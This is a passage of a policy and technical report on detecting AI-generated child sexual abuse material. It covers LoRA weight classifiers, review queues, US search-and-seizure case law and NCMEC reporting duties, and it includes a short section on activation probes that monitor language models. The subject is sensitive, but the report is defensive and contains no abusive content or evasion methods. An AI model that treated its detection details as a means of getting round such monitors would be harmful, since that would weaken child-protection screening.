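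Δ*W* = γ*wa*<sup>T</sup>  and  Δ*Wx* = γ(*a*<sup>T</sup>*x*)*w*

where γ is the strength of the correction. The term in brackets measures how strongly the cue is present, and *w* represents what the LoRA adds to the picture.

Suppose *w* is (3, 4), *a* is (1, 0) and γ is 1. The correction is then a table with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). It turns the input (2, 5) into (6, 8), which is twice *w*. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the direction of *w* from the table, here (0.6, 0.8). This direction would stay the same if every number in the table were doubled. Real corrections combine several such terms, and the method keeps the direction of the strongest one, called *u*<sub>1</sub>. It joins the directions from all the chosen layers into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and gives the list to a simple classifier, all of which can be done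 on an ordinary processor.

The researchers used apparent age as a proxy concept, training LoRAs on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. They used no CSAM LoRAs or sexual content. The classifier distinguished the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.4% at 90% recall.

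A larger benchmark of 957 LoRAs covered age and six other kinds of subject, including birds, scenes and textures. On this benchmark, *u*<sub>1</sub> reached 0.976. When the researchers tried to predict the training settings from *u*<sub>1</sub>, they did no better than chance, so the direction seems to reflect what a LoRA learned rather than how its maker trained it.

Most uploads to a hosting site have nothing to do with age, and a useful detector should not confidently assign them to an age group. The researchers ran the age detector on 627 LoRAs of birds, objects and other unrelated subjects, and none scored above 0.7 for any age group. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 627 is compatible with an error rate of about 0.5%, which would mean about 1,400 mistakes in 300,000 uploads.

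The detector's score for "child" also rose steadily as the share of children's pictures in a LoRA's training data increased from 10% to 90%, passing the midpoint at about 55%. The training data for abusive LoRAs may well include adult pornography, so a host would need a cut-off well below the midpoint.

### Where the two methods agree and differ

Africa and colleagues also ran Gaussian probing on their own LoRAs, which allows a direct comparison.

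| | Gaussian probing | Weight directions (*u*<sub>1</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Activations while the model removes noise | The LoRA's weights |
| Hardware | Graphics processor | Ordinary processor |
| CSAM LoRAs tested | 126 | None |
| AUROC, three age groups | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| AUROC, animal genera | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| AUROC, seven kinds of subject | 0.986 | 0.976 |

The weight directions were better on age, and Gaussian probing was better on birds, scenes and textures. Combining the two raised the AUROC on the seven subjects to at least 0.993, so each detects something the other misses. A host could run the low-compute weight check on every upload and use Gaussian probing only on those with raised scores, but it would then miss any abusive LoRA that the weight check scored low. Running both on every upload would be safer if the host has enough compute.

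Suriyakumar and colleagues found that classifiers on raw weights rely on size and on the style of an image collection, while Africa and colleagues got excellent results from weights alone. The main difference is that Africa and colleagues used *u*<sub>1</sub>, which discards size and keeps only direction. The size of the corrections was a much weaker signal in their study too, with an AUROC of 0.850.

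Style remains a concern for both methods. Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on LoRAs from one image collection and tested it on bird LoRAs from another. Its AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. All the faces in the age test came from a single collection, so its score of 0.993 would probably be lower on LoRAs that users trained on their own pictures.

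The second study's results also suggest an answer to the hashing problem. Re-saving a LoRA at 4-bit precision hardly affected the age detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.990. In the seven-subject benchmark, the LoRA with the *u*<sub>1</sub> most similar to a given LoRA's showed the same kind of subject 90% of the time. Hotlines could therefore try sharing the directions of known abusive LoRAs as perceptual hashes for models. But two LoRAs can show the same kind of subject without being copies, so someone would first have to compare the similarity between versions of the same LoRA with the similarity between unrelated LoRAs.

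### What these methods can miss

The main constraint is the supply of labelled examples. A classifier works only for the base model it was trained on, so every popular new generator requires new examples. CSAM LoRAs for a new base model become available only after offenders have made them and an authorised organisation has obtained them. Proxy LoRAs are available sooner, since any developer can legally train a few hundred within days of a generator's release. The weight-based classifier came close to its best performance with 80 LoRAs per category, and even three per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87.

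An age detector alone does not recognise abuse, however. It would also flag a LoRA that a children's illustrator trained on drawings of her characters, or one that a parent made from family photographs. A host would have to combine it with a detector for sexual content, and nobody has shown that *u*<sub>1</sub> works when one LoRA has learned both. Each LoRA in the benchmark had learned a single concept. In an abusive LoRA, the strongest direction might represent the sexual content, the child or an artistic style. The age detector is more immediately useful to a host such as Civitai, whose terms prohibit models for making photorealistic images of minors, whether sexual or not. There, a score indicating a minor is direct evidence of a breach.

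Both studies examine one LoRA at a time, but users often load several together. A LoRA trained on adult pornography and another trained on innocent pictures of a child could each correctly pass a CSAM screen and still produce CSAM when combined. Testing every pair is impractical because 100,000 LoRAs form about five billion pairs. A host that also runs the models can check which LoRAs a user combines and scan the output. A host that only offers downloads has to decide which individual LoRAs are too risky because of what they could produce with others, and could, for instance, refuse any that reproduce a real child's likeness.

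The methods also don't assess the base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues define their target as a LoRA trained directly on CSAM. A general image generator may be able to produce CSAM through concept fusion without any such training, so there would be no suspicious LoRA to find. Detecting this capability from the base model's weights or activations would be much harder, partly because a classifier can learn from thousands of LoRAs but there are only a few dozen widely used base models. For base models, the contents of the training data and tests with proxy concepts remain better evidence.

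Africa and colleagues found that most of the deliberate disguises they tried had little effect, but two worked moderately well, and they withheld those. Recall on live uploads will therefore probably be lower than in either study. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that some organisations may start using Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn, and they ask researchers to report weaknesses privately first. If hosts published how many flagged LoRAs their moderators confirmed as abusive, outsiders would have a first measure of precision on real uploads.

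### Activation monitors for language models

Developers of language models also use activations to check individual conversations while the model runs. The model already computes activations to answer, so a probe, which is a small classifier that reads them, adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the researchers developed new designs for long inputs. Pairing a probe with a second language model prompted to judge the request gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse.

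Gemini's probes detect kinds of requests that their developers chose in advance. A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language, which can also reveal problems that nobody expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description must contain more information for the reconstruction to be closer. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers check important findings with other methods.

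Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of AI monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers could use probes in the same way to stop a suspicious request before the image is complete. It would need activations from abusive requests, which are as hard to obtain legally as the images themselves, so it would probably also have to start with proxy concepts. Such probes don't help with models that users download. The last chance to use those models' activations is when the host screens the file before publishing it.

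## Human review queues

A flag from a hash list, classifier or probe gives a company a reason to look at an item. Trained reviewers then decide whether to dismiss the flag, block the picture, suspend the account or report the user.

### From flag to appeal

If an output classifier flags 12 pictures that one user of an image generator made in ten minutes, the software first groups them into a single case. Otherwise several reviewers might each get a few of the pictures, and none would notice that the user kept refining the same request. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends grouping reports in a similar way, by user or incident instead of one report per file.

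The case then gets a priority score. A simple version multiplies the probability that the flag is correct by an urgency rating. A cartoon with a probability of 0.95 and an urgency of 1 scores 0.95. A conversation in which the user writes about a child in their home might have a probability of only 0.3 but an urgency of 10, so it scores 3 and goes first. The score should also rise with waiting time, or low-urgency cases might never reach a reviewer.

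The first reviewer dismisses the case, confirms it or asks for a second opinion. The second reviewer should not see the first one's vote, because the Dutch police reviewers described earlier agreed more often when they could see their colleagues' votes. A company with few reviewers can reserve second opinions for doubtful cases and for decisions that could seriously harm a user.

Reporting a user requires stronger evidence than blocking an image. OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends a written playbook that specifies who reviews reports, how urgent cases are escalated, and who may decide on action against a user.

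A user who appeals should get a new reviewer and a chance to explain, for example that a doctor asked for the photograph. If the mistake came from a hash list, the company should tell the list's owner, because other companies may be flagging the same picture. If the company has already reported the user, it should also correct the report.

Appeals reveal only the wrongful actions that users complain about. To find abuse that reviewers wrongly dismissed, a company has to re-review a random sample of dismissed cases. If it checks 200 and finds no mistakes, up to 1.5% of dismissals could still be wrong, or about 40 out of 2,700.

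### Hash matches, classifier flags and prompts

When a file matches a hash, someone has usually already judged the original image, so the reviewer mainly has to confirm that the match is correct. This can be difficult because the company may not have the original to compare. Google apparently doesn't keep the images behind its own hashes, according to a footnote in a 2024 decision of the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Without the original, the reviewer has only the new file and the category that a colleague assigned to the old one.

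A classifier flag comes without any earlier human judgement, so the reviewer must decide whether the person looks under 18 and whether the picture is sexual. Reviewers will have to dismiss far more classifier flags than hash matches.

A suspicious prompt may have no image to review because the model refused it. The reviewer then has to judge the user's intent, and the prompt alone is rarely enough, since a sentence about abuse could come from an offender, a novelist, or a survivor looking for help. For a chatbot, the reviewer needs the surrounding conversation, the model's answers, and any earlier blocked requests. For an image generator, the reviewer also needs any uploaded image, the edits in order, and a record of whether the user received the result.

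The more context reviewers see, the more they intrude on private conversations. OpenAI recommends that reports of suspected enticement include enough of the chat to make its meaning clear but leave out unnecessary personal data. A review tool can follow the same principle by first showing only the messages around the flag and recording when a reviewer opens the rest.

### How many reviewers a service needs

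Take a hypothetical service that generates two million images a day, of which 200 are CSAM. It uses the output classifier from the earlier example, whose middle cut-off catches 84% of CSAM and flags 0.135% of harmless images. Further assumptions are:

- A first look takes one minute.
- All the CSAM and 5% of the harmless images go to a second reviewer, who spends four minutes on each.
- A reviewer spends five hours of each shift on the queue and works 220 days a year, while the queue runs every day.

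At the middle cut-off, the classifier flags 168 abuse images and 2,700 harmless ones a day. Initial reviews take 2,868 minutes, and second reviews of 303 images take another 1,212, which adds up to 68 hours a day. That is 24,820 hours a year, and each reviewer supplies 1,100, so the service needs 23 reviewers. In the other rows, the cut-off changes by a fifth of a standard deviation at a time.

| Cut-off | CSAM flagged per day | Harmless images flagged per day | False positive rate | Review hours per day | Reviewers employed |
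|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly stricter | 158 | 1,374 | 0.07% | 41 | 14 |
| Middle | 168 | 2,700 | 0.14% | 68 | 23 |
| Slightly looser | 177 | 5,110 | 0.26% | 117 | 39 |
| Looser again | 184 | 9,321 | 0.47% | 202 | 67 |

Lowering the cut-off one step from the middle setting finds about nine more abuse images a day and requires 16 more reviewers. If the company lowers it without hiring anyone, the queue grows by 49 hours of work every day. The company may then flag more abuse but take longer to act on any of it.

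Grouping related images can increase review capacity without hiring more reviewers. If reviewers could judge two related images in the minute a first look takes, the service would need 15 reviewers at the middle cut-off instead of 23.

A service also needs spare capacity, because flags arrive unevenly. Suppose it can handle 10% more than the average day's work. A day with twice the usual number of flags leaves 68 hours of unfinished review, which takes ten days to clear. In a first-come, first-served queue, a flag about a child in immediate danger could wait behind that backlog, so good priority scores matter most when the backlog is largest.

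### Why it matters who opened the file

In the US, human review can also determine whether police may open the file without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but it doesn't restrict companies that search on their own initiative. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a company's search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what the company already found.

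The Supreme Court's leading case is *Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, and federal agents could then examine the contents without a warrant. In *Walter* (1980), private individuals had read the labels on misdelivered films but had not watched them, and the agents who watched the films needed a warrant. Courts disagree about whether a hash match is more like opening the package or reading the label.

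The Tenth Circuit decided an early case, *Ackerman*, in 2016. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and nobody at AOL opened the message. NCMEC opened it and looked at all four. The court treated NCMEC as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and held that its search had gone further than AOL's. Opening the email and the other three attachments could have exposed private material that AOL had never examined. The court did not decide whether the result would have been different if NCMEC had opened only the matched image.

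In *United States v. Luke Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), Google had reported four email attachments because of hash matches, without anyone opening them, and an officer then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search, partly because the officer learned details that Google's report did not contain. It vacated Wilson's conviction.

In *Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that police needed a warrant to open a file that Google had identified only by hash matching. A Google employee had previously looked at somebody else's matching file, but the court reasoned that this could not remove Maher's privacy in his own file. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith, and added that the match may well have been enough to get a warrant.

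The Fourth Circuit joined this side in March 2026 with *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Thacker, 2026). Google had matched 156 files, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. NCMEC opened the same 31. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant, which the court held unlawful. The court still allowed the evidence from Lowers's home because police found it more than a year after the report reached NCMEC, through a long chain of other events.

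The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020), and the Eleventh Circuit followed them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026). Google employees had viewed three of the four reported files in that case, and software had matched the fourth by its hash. The court held that police could open the fourth file too. Judge Newsom rejected the comparison of a hash to a label, because software calculates a hash from the whole file. He found it virtually certain that a matching file was the same one an employee had judged before.

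This reasoning is strong for cryptographic hashes but weaker for perceptual ones. According to the evidence in *Brillhart*, any change to a file changes Google's hash. In *Lowers*, however, Google stated in an affidavit that its matching finds "exact or very similar" images, and Thacker noted that nobody had given the court evidence of its error rate. The *Brillhart* opinion also cites an error rate of one in 50 billion, a figure long associated with PhotoDNA. Researchers have found no published test of that figure.

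The D.C. Circuit addressed this difference in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (Pan, 2026), decided on 31 July. Google's video software had flagged about 220 files and sent 19 reports without human review. The software also matches slightly modified videos and videos that contain only part of a known one. Judge Pan wrote that the court knew of no decision applying the private search rule to an inexact match, and declined to apply it here. The evidence remained admissible because the detective had later asked a magistrate judge for a warrant, and the judge told him he didn't need one.

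| Court | Had the company opened the disputed files? | Did police need a warrant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 2018 | No | No | Evidence allowed |
| Sixth Circuit, 2020 | No | No | Evidence allowed |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | No | Yes | Conviction vacated |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | No | Yes | Evidence allowed |
| Fourth Circuit, March 2026 | No | Yes | Evidence allowed |
| Eleventh Circuit, July 2026 | No | No | Evidence allowed |
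| D.C. Circuit, July 2026 | No | Undecided | Evidence allowed |

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the same question in January 2026, holding that police had not exceeded the scope of Snapchat's search when they viewed a video flagged with PhotoDNA, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant, Michael Gasper, asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) listed it for the justices' conference of 28 September.

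A company's terms of service might make the private search rule unnecessary. In *United States of America v. Adam Blocker* (Easterbrook, 2026), the Seventh Circuit held that a Dropbox user had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in his files by accepting terms that let the company review and disclose them. The Second and Fourth Circuits had rejected similar arguments about Google's terms. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026), filed in October, Blocker's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. They rely on *Chatrie*, decided earlier that year, in which the Court held that people don't give up their privacy from the government just by using their phones in ordinary ways.

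Police can also proceed without opening the file. In *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (Law.co, 2026), an agent had viewed hash-matched images that nobody at Microsoft, Google or NCMEC had opened. The government did not defend the viewing on appeal, but the Seventh Circuit upheld the later warrant to search Braun's home without relying on the agent's descriptions of the images. The companies' record of reliable reports, a suggestive file name and an earlier report about Braun's online contact with girls were together enough to support the warrant. The government conceded that a CyberTipline report alone would not have been enough to search a home.

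The safest practice for a company that reports across the US is therefore to have a person open each file before reporting it, and to state in the report which files that person viewed. Opening only a sample leaves the unopened files in doubt, as *Lowers* shows. The review must also remain the company's own choice, because a search made on the government's behalf no longer counts as private.

Human review matters even more for generated images than for known ones, because when a classifier flags a new picture, no employee has ever seen it or a copy of it. The *Brillhart* ruling depended on a person having already viewed the image, and Newsom expressly left open whether a private search requires that. If a company forwards classifier-flagged images without opening them, police may therefore need a warrant even in the circuits that accept hash matches.

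### Is the image synthetic, and does a child need help?

Reviewers increasingly have to judge whether a picture came from a camera or a model. Kale and colleagues describe a particularly difficult case, in which an offender has used a generator to change part of a real abuse photograph. Reviewers may then be unable to tell whether the picture shows ongoing abuse, a victim whom police have already rescued, or a scene that never happened.

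A generator's developer can often tell whether its own system made a picture by checking its records. For an upload from elsewhere, the reviewer may find a watermark that a generator added, or provenance data, which record how someone made or edited the file. Their absence proves little, because many generators add neither and files can lose their metadata when people share them.

OpenAI recommends three labels for reports: AI-generated with high confidence, suspected AI-generated, and unknown. The third label is useful because it lets reviewers record doubt. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged pictures are real photographs, and reviewers who must choose between "real" and "synthetic" are right 90% of the time for both kinds. They will label 860 pictures synthetic, including five real photographs. Those five would wait longest if the company handled "synthetic" cases last.

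Even a correct label for how an image was made doesn't show whether a child is in danger. A fake made from a school photograph can be part of an attempt to extort that pupil. A user who generates images of an imaginary child may mention in the same conversation that they are babysitting that evening. Reviewers should therefore assess separately how the image was made and whether anything in the case points to a real child at risk, and prioritize cases by that risk.

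On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated CSAM that does not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). A reviewer usually can't tell whether a face belongs to a particular child, which is a reason to preserve the prompt, any reference picture and the name of the model for investigators, and to leave the legal classification to them.

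### Protecting reviewers

Kale and colleagues warn that viewing CSAM carries substantial risks for reviewers, including trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, and they list reducing human exposure as an open research problem. At the middle cut-off in the example above, two people look at each of 168 abuse images a day. With about 14 reviewers on duty, each sees roughly 25 abuse images per shift, or about 5,400 a year.

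Some common protective measures reduce each reviewer's exposure, while others reduce the total. Cutting daily queue time from five hours to four would lower each reviewer's exposure to about 20 abuse images per shift, but it would raise the staff from 23 to 29 and leave the total number of views unchanged. Skipping the second opinion in unmistakable cases would reduce the total but make decisions somewhat less accurate. Showing each reviewer only one picture from a group of near-identical ones would also reduce the total, but courts that require a warrant for unopened files might then treat the rest as unopened.

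A review tool can make material less vivid by opening every picture blurred and in greyscale, muting videos, and letting the reviewer reveal only the part needed for a decision. This should work well for obvious false positives, such as a beach scene without people, and less well for judging age, which depends on details of the face and body. A reviewer who has to study a blurred picture for longer may gain little. Before requiring these settings, a company should randomly assign reviewers to use either them or the ordinary display, and compare distress over several months as well as speed and errors.

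A higher false positive rate reduces the number of abuse images each reviewer sees, because harmless pictures take up more of the shift. At the slightly looser cut-off in the example, each reviewer sees only about 15 per shift. But more people are exposed to abuse images, and a reviewer who dismisses nearly everything can easily miss the rare real case. The number of abuse images per shift is therefore a poor measure of wellbeing on its own. OpenAI's guidance recommends training, support and a wellbeing programme for reviewers, as well as tools that limit unnecessary exposure.

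### What language models can take over

Language models are well suited to preparing cases for human review. They can translate a conversation, find the few relevant messages in a long one, group related cases and draft the factual part of a report. Reviewers can check all of this against the original text, and most of it spares them from looking at images.

OpenAI goes further and recommends audited AI systems that look for signs of exploitation and put the most urgent cases first, with a person reviewing each case before the company reports it. OpenAI sells such models, and its recommendation includes no error rates. The Gemini tests described earlier, which paired a probe with a language model, provide some indirect support, but they concerned cyberattacks rather than exploitation.

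Filtering images with a language model before human review could be valuable even if the model makes mistakes. If it dismissed 80% of the harmless images in the capacity example and 5% of the abuse images, the service could use the loosest cut-off in the table and send reviewers about 175 abuse images and 1,864 harmless ones a day. Reviewers would see more abuse images and fewer harmless ones than at the middle cut-off without the filter, and 18 reviewers could handle the work instead of 23. The gain would shrink if the model tended to miss the same difficult images as reviewers or the classifier.

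The 5% is the number to worry about, because no person reviews the cases that a model closes. In the caption tests described earlier, a language model that read only text missed many images of children, so a model that reads only the prompt should not close a case about an image. If the model also examines the image, the company should have people check a random sample of its dismissals, as it would for a new reviewer. The company should also run the model inside its own secure system, since sending suspected CSAM to an outside supplier could break the law.

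Human reviewers should decide whether to report a user, suspend an account for child abuse or reject an appeal. They should also judge cases where someone's age is in doubt or there is any sign that a child is in danger. Mistakes in these cases do the most harm, and the relevant facts often lie outside the file. A model's recommendation can still influence reviewers, as a colleague's vote can, so they should record their own view before seeing it.

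US law gives companies another reason to keep human reviewers. No ruling described here treats a model's examination of a new picture as a private search that lets police open the file without a warrant. Replacing reviewers with a model could spare staff from looking at the images, but it could also leave police waiting for warrants in urgent cases.

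## Legal duties to report and remove

A US company that knows a user has uploaded CSAM must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. This duty comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2008, long before image generators, and fits some AI cases better than others.

### The US duty to report

The duty applies to "providers", companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing services to the public. Email services and social networks clearly qualify. Remote computing means storing or processing data for users over a network, which seems to cover a company that generates images on its own servers or a site that stores people's LoRAs. A lab that only publishes a model for download fits neither category well.

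Several AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, already send reports to NCMEC. NCMEC also accepts voluntary reports, so this doesn't prove that the law requires these companies to report. According to NCMEC, 23% of the companies registered to report are based outside the US and signed up voluntarily.

Under the U.S. Code, a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain federal laws. Actual knowledge doesn't include what a provider could have found by looking. If the facts suggest only that someone may be planning a CSAM offence, the provider may report but doesn't have to.

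The listed offences include producing, distributing, receiving and possessing CSAM. The U.S. Congress' REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024) added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The list does not include Section 1466A, which covers obscene pictures of children who don't exist, although the earlier reporting law, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, did. A company must therefore report a generated image that looks like a photograph of abuse, but apparently not an obscene cartoon.

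The provider alone decides how much information to include in a report. It may send the user's email and IP address, the time, the location, the image and the whole conversation, or almost nothing. Congress added the words "at the sole discretion of the provider" in 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

The one-year preservation rule described earlier also covers other reasonably accessible files that give context. For an image generator, these could include the prompts and earlier versions of the picture.

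A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine, which the REPORT Act raised considerably:

| | Maximum for a first failure | Maximum for later failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 million monthly users | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fewer than 100 million monthly users | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Any provider before May 2024 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The Act also protects people who were minors when an abuse image was made of them. They or their parents can now send a copy to the CyberTipline without risking a lawsuit or criminal charge for doing so.

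Section 2258A does not require a company to monitor its users or scan for CSAM. This limit protects privacy and helps prosecutors, since courts may treat a search the government requires as the government's own. But a company that never scans will learn of little abuse and have little to report.

### Four AI cases

| What the company finds | Must a provider report it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
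| A hash match in its training data | Probably, if the match is correct | Whether an unchecked match counts as knowledge |
| Known CSAM that a user uploaded | Yes | The same, if nobody has looked at the file |
| A generated image that looks like a photograph | Usually | How the law treats children who don't exist |
| A text prompt that the model refused | Sometimes | Whether the prompt is an attempted crime |

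A correct hash match in training data shows that someone published CSAM, and the duty to report isn't limited to crimes by the company's own users. The previous law covered what a company learned "while engaged in providing" its service. The current law omits this phrase, which suggests that a company like Amazon, which counts as a provider because of its other services, must also report what it finds in training data.

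It is harder to say when a match gives a company knowledge of a violation. An exact match with a verified hash is strong evidence of a crime, but a match at a very loose threshold is not. Amazon used such a threshold, and its reviewers later found that 99.60% of the flags were wrong. A company could reasonably argue that such a flag doesn't show an "apparent" violation until a person has checked it. A report about training data also has no user to identify. Its most useful information is the web address where the company found the image, because NCMEC can then ask the site's host to remove it.

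Known CSAM uploaded by a user is the clearest case to report, because the company has the user's account, the time of the upload, usually an IP address, and often an instruction that shows what the user wanted.

The federal definition of CSAM includes realistic computer-generated pictures, so a company should normally report one even if its output classifier blocked it before the user saw it. If the child doesn't exist, the *Anderegg* ruling on possession at home makes it less certain that there was a crime, but the ruling doesn't settle whether someone may create such an image on a company's servers or send it to others. A company may also want to report a cartoon that falls outside the reporting duty, but its legal immunity is less clear there because the immunity is tied to that duty.

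A refused prompt produces no image, but federal law also punishes attempts to produce or obtain CSAM, so a clear and serious request could be an apparent crime that the company must report. An attempt requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime, and it is debatable whether typing one sentence is enough. Repeated requests, or an uploaded photograph of a real child, are much stronger evidence of an attempt. If the user describes plans to meet a child, the enticement offence may apply regardless of what the user asked the model to draw.

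OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* asks states to make clear that intentional prompts can count as attempts even when a safeguard blocks the result. Clearer state laws would help prosecutors but wouldn't change the federal list of offences that companies must report.

### What NCMEC received in 2025

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports. NCMEC passed more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

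Some 1.5 million reports had a connection with generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides them as follows, with each figure a minimum except Amazon's:

| Reports connected with generative AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, without actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Other reports of CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
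| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with AI, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Only 7,000 reports, about one in 200, clearly concern users who made or had AI-generated CSAM. The 145,000 reports about altered files may involve much more of it, but NCMEC doesn't say how many of those users succeeded in making it. These users started from existing CSAM, so hash matching at upload could have caught them whenever the file was already known. Hash matching therefore seems more useful to AI companies than the novelty of generated images would suggest.

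The categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, while subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference, and rounding probably accounts for only part of it.

NCMEC also recognises far more AI-generated files than companies label. Its staff identified the 158,000 mentioned earlier, while companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The reporting form has had an option to label such files since October 2023. Some companies may not bother to use it, but a social network often can't tell how a user's picture was made.

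Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty. The number of reports connected with AI also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which companies scan, what they look for and how they fill in the form.

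### One checkbox with several meanings

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The newspaper said in its headline that AI-generated images of abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim of rapid growth.

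In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned its training data for matches with known images of real victims. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the misunderstanding about these reports to the CyberTipline form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defined the checkbox as marking files believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for real abuse images in training data, for text prompts, and for known CSAM that a user had uploaded to an AI tool. Unless the company added an explanation, all these reports looked the same.

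At least 78% of the reports in the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM. Many involved no CSAM at all, because most of Amazon's matches turned out to be false.

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public record and replace the checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising its reporting systems, a multi-year project that should allow more detailed reports. But it pointed out that companies decide what to include, so even with a better form it would lack any information they withheld. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

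NCMEC can't force a company to explain its reports, because the law leaves their contents to the provider. But it had known for about a year that companies used the checkbox in different ways, and could have said so when it published the totals. Even a menu with "training data", "upload", "output" and "prompt" would have prevented most of the confusion, provided that Amazon chose the right option. Amazon could also have explained its reports from the start, as Pfefferkorn notes. Its AI division sent about 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in early 2025.

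Pfefferkorn also concludes that there was never a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it are rare. But NCMEC's full-year figures, published two months later, show that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon rose from about 105,000 in the first half of 2025 to at least 225,000 in the second. Most of these reports don't clearly describe a generated image, so they don't support the original headline, but there are too many of them to dismiss AI misuse as a counting error.

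### OpenAI's proposals for better reports

OpenAI's April 2026 proposals would organise each report around four questions:

- Who was involved: the suspected offender's account, email address and phone number, and any information about the victim.
- What happened: the file, its hash, the prompt, whether AI made the content, and whether a child may be in imminent danger.
- Where it happened: at least whether the activity took place inside or outside the US.
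- When it happened: the times of the activity, its detection and the report, and the order of any repeated attempts.

OpenAI also recommends sending device identifiers and IP port numbers where the law allows it. A port number can help police find one customer among many who share an IP address.

The "where" question addresses a common fault in industry reports. NCMEC says that more than 10% of those it received in 2025, over two million, lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, so it could not refer them to a local police force. Amazon's reports could account for about half of these. NCMEC lists 12 companies that left out this information in most of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. It says that Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

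These proposals suit reports about a user much better than reports about training data, where the web address and the matching hash matter most. They are also voluntary. OpenAI has an interest in standards it already has the staff to meet, but the details it recommends would help investigators. Its advice to combine related files into one report would make annual totals harder to compare, because one report could cover a single picture or several hundred.

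### Why companies report too much

A company can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly failing to report but faces no fine for sending useless reports, so it can have a strong incentive to report even doubtful flags. In an invented example, an automated report costs the company 10 cents, the fine is $850,000, and failing to report a real case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to that fine. Each missed case then has an expected cost of $85, and reporting a flag is cheaper than ignoring it whenever the flag has more than about a 0.12% chance of being correct. Amazon's flags, at 0.4%, would exceed that threshold.

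A careful company could instead have a person check each flag first. Suppose this costs 50 cents, and every report costs NCMEC and the police $5 in staff time. For a million flags with a precision of 0.4%, the costs would be:

| | Cost to the company | Cost to NCMEC and police | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | $100,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,100,000 |
| Check each flag, then report | $500,400 | $20,000 | $520,400 |

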